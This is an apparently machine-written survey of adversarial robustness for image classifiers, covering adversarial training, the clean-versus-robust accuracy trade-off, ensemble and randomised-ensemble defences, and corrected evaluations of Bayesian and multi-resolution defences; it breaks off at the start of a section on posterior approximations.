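# Bayesian and ensemble training for clean accuracy and adversarial robustness

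## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what adversarial training costs

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this very well on ordinary photographs. But someone who knows a network's workings can usually make it mislabel a photograph by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on these examples. This makes the network much harder to fool, but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

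Some methods try to recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, or to add further robustness, by using many networks instead of one. Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over a network's weights, while ensembles combine several separately trained networks. How much accuracy either approach can recover depends on why accuracy fell, which researchers still dispute.

### Two accuracies and a budget

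*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, then z is an adversarial example for x when z is a valid image, the classifier labels z wrongly, and the distance between x and z is at most ε. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is meaningful only for a specified distance measure.

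CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A change this small is hard to see, but the attacker may shift all 3,072 numbers at once, each in its most harmful direction, and the small effects add up. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the change, and the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget.

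Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker alters the pictures within the budget. If a network labels 87 of 100 pictures correctly and an attacker can make it mislabel 37 of those, its clean accuracy is 87% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

True robust accuracy requires the right answer at every point within the budget, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the measured value is an upper estimate, and a better attack can only lower it.

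### Adversarial training and the PGD step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its label, S for the set of changes within the budget, and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker chooses a change from S to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses θ to minimize the resulting loss (the outer minimum).

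Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the inner problem approximately. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient gives, for every colour value, the direction that raises the loss. Each step moves the value by α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls it back if it is further from its original value than the budget allows. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. If a red value, originally 120, starts at 123 and increasing it raises the loss, it moves to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts to 128. After the last step, the trainer updates the weights on the altered picture as though it were an ordinary training example. Computing the extra gradients makes adversarial training typically take more than ten times as long as standard training.

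Early experiments already showed that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, but the adversarially trained network kept 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. They also found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything useful and give every image the same label.

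### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD is a good attack, but it fails in some well-understood ways. Croce and Hein attribute these failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network gives its answer a probability close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks to nearly zero, and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Nearly every gradient entry vanished this way in one published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help find them.

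Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to a picture that flips its predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed on. For more than 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly always lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

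RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on this test. It fixes the attack budget at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It excludes some kinds of classifier, including any that use randomness at prediction time, because Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that works reliably on them. The exclusion covers several methods in this report, which draw a network at random for each query. Both random and averaged classifiers need to be tested with attacks designed for them.

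AutoAttack results are not conclusive for ordinary networks either. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise the leaderboard for measuring robustness at a single perturbation budget rather than across a range. When they varied ε under the ℓ2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved five or more places in the ranking. Their attack ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models under the ℓ∞ norm. A lead of about one percentage point at ε = 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

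### Why clean accuracy falls

The best-known explanation for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is that some of the most useful information in a picture is also the easiest to tamper with. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. A large number d of weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is tiny. Each weak feature predicts the label poorly on its own, but their average predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the average is right more than 99% of the time.

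An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Together, the weak features then strongly indicate the wrong label. The strong feature, at ±1, barely changes.

No classifier can therefore have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of clean inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier can err on at most a fifth of those, and on the rest it must follow the weak features against the strong one. An attacker can flip the weak features on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these from inputs where the strong feature is wrong, so it errs on at least four in five of them, which leaves at most 19% robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), where p is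 the probability that the strong feature is right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures, so it loses over four points of clean accuracy but is far more accurate under attack. More data would not remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the distribution itself.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real photographs contain features that help predict the label but are not robust. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until a standard network assigned it a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, since a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat". Yet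 a new network trained only on these pictures scored 63.3% on the ordinary, correctly labelled test set when the new classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

A little of that 63.3% may come from robust features leaking through. The harder version of the experiment controlled for this by choosing the new class from the old one by a fixed rule (every dog becomes a cat, say), so that the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7%, so the invisible perturbations must carry real information about the classes. A network loses that information when adversarial training teaches it to ignore the perturbations.

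Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a dial. They split robust error into two parts: natural error, the share of clean inputs the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error, the share it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each:

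L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any difference between the prediction on the clean picture x and on its worst perturbed version x′. In practice it is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The trainer picks the weight 1/λ. With a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 the dial behaved as follows under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, which is about 8/255:

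| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the TRADES weight increases, robustness improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On a larger network, TRADES with weight 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, against 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training under the same attack.

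### Is the conflict real?

Some researchers dispute that the loss of clean accuracy is inevitable, and one objection is that the definition of robustness can require wrong predictions. Zhang and colleagues motivate TRADES with a toy example in which the true label alternates along a line in stretches of length ε. A perfect classifier there has 100% robust error, but only because robustness requires a constant prediction within the perturbation budget and the true label changes within it. Benchmark budgets are supposed to be small enough to prevent this, though a milder form of the objection still applies.

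Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that an adversarially trained network's output scores moved less under attack on pictures where the attack succeeded than on pictures where it failed. They conclude that training pushes too hard for unchanging scores, and propose letting a network's internal response grow in proportion to the perturbation as long as the label doesn't change. Another possible explanation is that hard pictures may get less confident scores to begin with, which leaves less room for movement. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, weakened the training attack on pictures that could be flipped with less than a tenth of the perturbation budget. This hardly changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. If that holds generally, some of the clean accuracy usually lost in adversarial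 training is lost without any gain in robustness.

The other explanation is a shortage of data. *Robust Alignment* also contains a theorem about a simple problem with two Gaussian classes. In this problem, the gap between standard and robust error grows with the number of dimensions d, and on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a practical way to use unlabelled data. A standard network labels extra pictures, and the robust network then trains on both the original and the newly labelled pictures, optionally with the TRADES penalty.

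The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only because training data is scarce. On RobustBench, extra data clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when the training set was very small, most visibly on handwritten digits, and lowered it as the set grew. Scarcity alone doesn't easily explain that result. More data can improve a robust network without bringing it level with a standard network trained on the same data. Probably scarcity and an inherent conflict between the two accuracies both play a part, but the theorems can't show how much each contributes, since each theorem holds for a data distribution chosen for the proof.

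### The size of the gap

Papers on robust training tend to compare robust models with each other, which hides how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards with networks trained the standard way. Its reference points include the best, the median and the top-ten median standard model on public leaderboards, each with and without models that used extra data, and the best standard model as of the year each robust model came out. It also uses the clean accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, because the gap to the best standard model also includes accuracy lost by using an older or weaker design.

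| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean / robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% / 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% / 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% / 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% / 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

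Gaps are mean differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

The comparisons between models with exactly the same architecture are the most trustworthy. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the same architecture and used a related one, which can make the accuracy gap look too small or too large. On CIFAR-10, the reference for the very large WideResNet-70-16 is 95.34%, taken from the smaller WideResNet-40-8. That is below the 96.0% listed for WideResNet-28-10, so the comparison probably understates how much clean accuracy the largest robust models lose. Bunzel seems to have used the same reference for the top CIFAR-100 model, whose 75.13% clean accuracy and stated gap of 20.21 points add up to 95.34%. That is a CIFAR-10 score, so the −17.5 in the table probably overstates the loss.

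Given those repairs, adversarial training at the usual ℓ∞ budgets lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and perhaps 14 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure is almost identical to what Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. This is still not a controlled comparison, because training recipes differ and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group used extra data.

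The leading models also do better than the averages, which cover several years of models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the clean accuracy of the best standard model. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a standard one, has the smallest such gap on that leaderboard, at 4.3 points. The comparison includes no models newer than 2024, so it leaves out methods such as the two by Wang and co-authors.

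### Many networks instead of one

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. It begins with a prior, which says what weights are plausible before any data, and the training data turn this into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. To classify a picture, one averages the predicted probabilities over the posterior:

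p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw ≈ (1/K) · Σ p(y | x, wₖ)

The integral is intractable for any network of useful size, so people approximate the posterior, draw K sets of weights w₁ to w_K from it, and average the K predictions.

An ensemble uses the same average without the probability theory. It averages the output probabilities of K networks trained separately, perhaps from different random starting points. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ensemble gives 0.6.

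Two related effects could make the average better than the individual networks. The first is lower variance. Networks from two training runs on the same data disagree on some images by chance, and averaging cancels part of this random variation. If each member's output has variance σ² and any two members' outputs have correlation ρ, the average of K members has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.6σ². The benefit could be larger for adversarially trained networks, because their decision boundaries are more complicated and so harder to learn from limited data.

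The second is fewer shared errors. If three networks each misclassify 10% of pictures, independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. An attacker would likewise have to find one perturbation that fools most of the networks at once, which is harder if each has different weak spots.

Averaging networks may help only a little against attacks, because their weak spots may be similar. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile features, which would explain why an adversarial example made against one network so often fools another (called transfer). In the 2017 CIFAR-10 results, seven-step PGD cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, and the same attack computed on an independently trained copy cut it to 64.2%. About three fifths of the loss therefore transferred, so disagreement between the copies could have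 prevented at most the other two fifths in that case. A real attacker would target the average itself, which would reduce the possible benefit further.

Averaging also cannot restore information that every member ignores. In Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, each robust classifier relies on the one strong feature and is 95% accurate, and the average of a thousand of them is also 95% accurate. Averaging can reduce the part of the clean-accuracy gap that comes from chance and scarce data, but it can reduce the part that comes from discarded features only if some members keep those features and the ensemble can use them without losing robustness.

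## How to test a classifier that averages or draws at random

Each way of combining several trained networks needs its own kind of attack to test it. Several published claims of robustness for ensembles and Bayesian networks relied on attacks that didn't suit the classifier, and the measured robustness shrank or disappeared under attacks that did.

### Three classifiers from the same networks

Given five trained networks, one can use a single network, average the output probabilities of all five, or draw one at random for each query. Papers call both averaging and random drawing "ensembles", which makes their results easy to confuse.

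Robust accuracy means the same thing for an averaged predictor as for a single network, because each always gives the same answer to the same picture. A randomised ensemble does not, so each picture gets a fractional score. The attacker knows all five networks and how likely each one is to come up, but must choose a perturbation before the draw. If the most harmful perturbation fools two of five equally likely networks, the picture scores 60%. In the notation of Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, the robust accuracy is

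E[ min over δ in S of Σ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) = y} ]

where αᵢ is the probability of drawing network fᵢ, and 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

With no perturbation, the formula gives a weighted average of the members' clean accuracies, so random drawing can't beat the best member on clean pictures. Averaging probabilities can, because the other members' predictions can outweigh one member's mistake. Random drawing is attractive because it may add robustness while running only one network per query.

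Whether averaging or drawing at random does better under attack can depend on the attack's strength. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a network with random noise in its layers, so that each pass through it behaves like a slightly different network. On CIFAR-10, combining 50 passes was about 8 percentage points more accurate than a single pass under a weak attack, but less accurate under a strong one. Majority voting would produce this pattern, since the majority of 50 passes is right about 90% of the time if each pass has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 6% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

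A Bayesian neural network averages predictions over samples of its weights. It often draws new samples for each query, so its answers are also slightly random.

### Average loss and loss of the average

PGD looks for a perturbation that raises a loss, so anyone testing an averaged predictor has to choose which loss. One option is to compute each member's loss and average the results. The other is to average the members' probabilities first and compute the loss of that average. Suppose there are two classes, two members and two possible perturbations, A and B:

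| Perturbation | True-class probabilities | Average loss | Average probability | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 and 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.505 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.30 and 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The averaged predictor is barely right under A and wrong under B. An attacker who maximises the average of the members' losses picks A and wrongly records the picture as robust. This happens because cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Driving one member from wrong to extremely wrong therefore raises the average loss a great deal but hardly changes the average prediction. The loss of the averaged prediction is higher for B, so an attacker who maximises that loss finds the mistake.

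The gradients differ in the same way. At A, a small change in the first member's output score affects the average loss 98 times as much as the same change in the second member's score. Nearly all of the attack's gradient therefore comes from a member that is already fooled. With the loss of the average, the ratio is about 2 to 1.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends attacking the loss of the average prediction whenever the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is. The average loss is then at least as large as the loss of the average prediction, so a high average loss doesn't guarantee that the average prediction is wrong.

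B is also the better attack on a randomised ensemble, because it fools both members and leaves 0% accuracy, while A fools one and leaves 50%. But a higher loss of the average does not always mean a stronger attack here either. A perturbation that leaves true-class probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60 gives a higher loss of the average than one that leaves 0.45 and 0.45 (1.12 against 0.80), yet the first fools only one member and the second fools both. The strength of an attack on a randomised ensemble depends on how many members it fools, weighted by their chance of being drawn, and neither loss measures that directly.

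### Randomness and gradient masking

A random classifier also weakens gradient attacks that use a single new draw for each PGD step, because the gradient's direction changes somewhat between draws and the steps partly cancel. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages over many random draws before taking a step. For an averaged predictor, the attacker should average the probabilities across draws and then take the gradient of the loss. Some papers instead average the gradients of separate losses, which is the weaker average-loss attack.

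The number of draws an attack needs depends on how random the classifier is. Feng and colleagues used 10 weight samples per step to attack Bayesian networks and saw no need for more. Attacking a defence with heavy input noise, described below, took about 100 draws. For a randomised ensemble of a few networks, the attacker can compute the expectation exactly, without sampling.

Gradient masking can come from randomness, from the numerical saturation that Croce and Hein found in cross-entropy, or from the rule for combining members. If the output is the median of the members' scores, for example, small changes to most members don't affect it, so the gradient carries little information about those members.

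Transformations of the input can have a similar effect. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied ensembles that gave each network a differently transformed copy of the picture. They combined the networks by random drawing, voting and averaging. When an attacker could undo the transformations, as with rotations, PGD against the single most vulnerable network cut the ensemble's accuracy to about 33% on average. With transformations that lose information, such as compression, accuracy under PGD was around 50% whichever way they combined the networks, and adding more networks made little difference. They concluded that the remaining robustness came mainly from the irreversible transformations. Some of it may not be real robustness, because an attacker has trouble carrying a perturbation back through such a transformation. They also tested the ensembles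 with irreversible transformations only on adversarial examples transferred from other networks, which may have missed stronger attacks.

### Testing Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several claims that Bayesian networks resist attack without adversarial training. None of the claims held once they corrected the tests. Their seven recommendations come largely from the errors they found.

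The most common error was a double softmax. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and standard software for cross-entropy applies it automatically. Most Bayesian networks already output probabilities, because averaging requires them, so the software applies softmax a second time. With ten classes, a network that is certain of the right answer should have a loss of 0, and one that is certain of a wrong answer should have a very large loss. After a second softmax, these losses become 1.46 and 2.46. The loss is then nearly flat, which leaves the attack little gradient to follow. Every implementation Feng and colleagues examined had this error, and removing softmax from the loss function fixes it.

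During the test, normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, should stay fixed, or the prediction for one picture will depend on the other pictures in its batch. Random components such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, should stay on because they are part of the classifier being tested.

Feng and colleagues also advise watching the gradients throughout the attack. In one case, very large scores caused numerical overflow, which made the gradient exactly zero for many pictures, and the network looked robust until they rescaled the scores. Another check is to increase the perturbation budget. With a large enough budget, an attacker could replace any picture with a plain grey square, so accuracy must eventually collapse. If it doesn't, the attack is broken, and the next step is to look for gradient masking. If the network still seems robust after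 that, the tester can fix one or more weight samples and attack the resulting deterministic network.

If PGD still fails, they suggest AutoAttack. They also advise attacking whatever the system relies on, which matters for Bayesian networks because people often use them to flag doubtful inputs as well as to classify. An attack on such a system should make the network both wrong and confident. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps to attack accuracy and then 40 to attack the uncertainty estimate, while keeping the total change within the original budget.

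### The case for drawing at random

The argument for randomised ensembles comes from game theory. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses perturbations. They ask whether the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a single classifier and a single attack that are each the best reply to the other.

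Without a penalty for changing inputs, such an equilibrium can exist trivially, because the attacker loses nothing by moving every point towards the decision boundary. Pinot and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, so the attacker moves only the points close enough to the boundary to cross it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip those points came from, but this creates a new boundary and a new best attack. They prove that this process never reaches an equilibrium, so no deterministic classifier is the best choice against every attack.

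A defender can do better by mostly using the original classifier but sometimes drawing the one that relabels the strip, because each attack then succeeds only part of the time. In a small example with points from two classes, Pinot and colleagues count 8 successful attacks on the original classifier, 7 after adversarial training and an average of 6.5 on the mixture. They also prove that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better in the game with penalties. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, and it assumes that the attacker does not randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and prove that approximate equilibria then always exist.

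Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. They drew the first network 80% of the time and the second otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the pair had 80% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy under a PGD attack on the expected loss, compared with 83% and 42% for the first network alone.

The 55% figure is too high. As Dbouk and Shanbhag later pointed out, the second network has no robustness, so an attacker can fool it on every picture. The attacker can also fool the first network on at least 58% of pictures, leaving at most a 20% chance of a right answer on those. On the other 42%, the attacker can fool the second network, leaving at most an 80% chance. That gives an accuracy of at most 0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8, or about 45%, and a better attack could only lower it.

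### What the ARC attack found

Dbouk and Shanbhag explained in 2022 why PGD had missed these attacks. PGD follows the gradient of the expected loss, which combines the members' gradients into a single direction. For linear classifiers, this is the same as attacking an imaginary classifier whose weights are a blend of the members' weights, and a perturbation that fools this classifier may fool none of the real members.

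Suppose an input is a single number x, currently 0, with true label +1. Two classifiers have the scores 1 + x and 1 − x, and each predicts +1 when its score is positive. With a budget of 2, the attacker can fool the first by moving x to −2 or the second by moving it to +2, so the true robust accuracy under equal drawing is 50%. But the two gradients cancel at x = 0, so PGD starting there never moves and the measured robust accuracy is 100%.

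Starting from a random point would solve the problem in this example, but it didn't help with real networks. For one pair on CIFAR-10, measured robust accuracy was 61.1% with ordinary PGD and 63.0% with random starts and ten restarts. Restarts find perturbations with a higher expected loss, but these don't necessarily fool more members, just as perturbation A had the higher average loss but fooled only one member.

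Their alternative, ARC, considers the members one at a time, starting with the most likely to come up. It estimates the shortest route to an error for that member and keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for two-class linear classifiers that all get the input right, ARC always finds a harmful perturbation if one exists. For deep networks there is no such guarantee, but ARC did much better than PGD against pairs trained by Pinot and colleagues' method:

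| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest. In every case the pair looked more than 10 points better than the single network under PGD but was worse under ARC. These pairs used the robust network about 90% of the time, which explains the first row, since 90% of 45.7% is 41.1%, almost exactly the result under ARC. Adding the second network seems only to have sent a tenth of the queries to a network that the attacker could always fool, so the best policy was to use the adversarially trained network every time.

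### When random drawing does help

These results rule out one way of building randomised ensembles, but not the idea itself. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when two networks are better than one. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can make each network err, and let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either network but no single perturbation fools both. Random drawing beats the better network if and only if

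P > |η₁ − η₂|

The best policy is then to draw each network half the time, which gives an error under attack of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). If both networks have 50% robust accuracy and P is 10%, the pair has 55% robust accuracy. For Pinot and colleagues' pair, η₁ was about 0.58 and η₂ was 1, so P would have to exceed 42% for the pair to beat the first network alone. That is unlikely, because adversarial examples transfer readily between networks.

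The theory also limits how robust a randomised ensemble of any size can be. Such an ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, whereas averaging outputs carries no such guarantee. Two networks can at best halve the error of the less robust one, so together they can beat the better network only if the weaker one's error is less than twice the better one's. The members should therefore be about equally robust and have different weak spots.

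Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, to produce such networks. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later one starts from the previous network's weights and trains on attacks against the whole randomised ensemble so far, including itself, while the method adjusts the probabilities of drawing each member. Under ARC at 8/255, the results for ResNet-18 were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean / robust | CIFAR-100 clean / robust |
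|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 81.0% / 48.7% | 53.9% / 24.2% |
| Random draw from four trained independently | 81.0% / 51.4% | 54.3% / 26.7% |
| Random draw from four trained with BARRE | 83.5% / 52.1% | 54.6% / 26.9% |

Most of the extra robustness comes from drawing at random among independently trained robust networks, and BARRE adds less than a point. It adds more to clean accuracy, 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. Random drawing can't produce that gain, so the later networks must be more accurate individually. An averaged ensemble of four networks trained with MRBoost reached 85.1% clean and 52.2% robust accuracy, using four times the computation per query. Randomising gave the same robustness with less computation but lower clean accuracy. The gains over a single network are small enough that an attack somewhat stronger than ARC could erase them.

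### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robustness close to the best on RobustBench without adversarial training. Its defence combined random inputs, an internal ensemble and an unusual way of averaging, so it had most of the features that make testing difficult.

Their classifier first makes four copies of a CIFAR picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise, small shifts and colour changes to each copy, then scales the copies back to full size and stacks them into one input. The design was inspired by the human eye, which makes constant small movements and sees less sharply away from the centre.

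Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble from a single network by training a simple classifier on the output of each layer. They found that when a perturbation fools the final layer, most earlier layers still favour the right class. They combined the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop an attacker from changing the prediction by making one layer extremely confident. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores in every layer, and finally takes the third-highest score for each class.

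The strongest version without adversarial training combined three such networks. At a budget of 8/255, it had 90.2% clean and about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 67.7% and about 48% on CIFAR-100. The best leaderboard models at the time had robust accuracies of 73.7% and 42.7%, respectively. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for random classifiers, but on only 128 CIFAR-10 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. They also argued against gradient masking. When they optimised an image against the classifier, the changes looked like the target class to a person, so the gradients seemed to carry real information.

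Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. A plot of the loss around a picture was full of spikes, most of which vanished when they held the randomness fixed. To check the original test, they retrained the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

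Their own attack used known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier classifier, and tried the resulting pictures on the real one. Using the public code, they trained models with 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100, and measured robust accuracy on 100 pictures from each:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
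| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With expectation over transformation | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the better result of this attack and a second one on each image gave 10.9% and 13.6%. Removing CrossMax during the attack made the biggest difference on CIFAR-10, which suggests that CrossMax had mostly hidden the adversarial examples. The defence kept its high clean accuracy but was far less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

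The first version of this re-evaluation ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and mistakenly measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that perturbations could therefore reach 160/255, twenty times the limit, and that the near-zero robust accuracy first reported was wrong. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. They now save the attacked pictures and check them with a separate program, which would have caught the error.

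Fort also tested a stronger model than the public one, which used all 54 layers of the network. Fort reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack, less than half the accuracy originally claimed. Fort argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the classifier, because they also change what people see. At a lecture, the audience chose the same wrong labels as the classifier for two attacked pictures, a house that looked like a road and a sea that looked like mountains. But the audience had only a few labels to choose from, and two pictures are too few to show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations looked meaningful and others did not.

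## Whether Bayesian averaging alone gives robustness

If averaging over a posterior were enough to resist attack, a network trained only on clean images could be robust without losing any clean accuracy. The evidence that averaging is enough comes from a theorem about infinitely wide networks and experiments with small ones. Nobody has refuted the theorem, but it proves less than it seems to, and the experimental results did not hold under corrected attacks.

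### Four approximations to the posterior

The theorem assumes the exact posterior, so it matters how closely a practical method approximates it.

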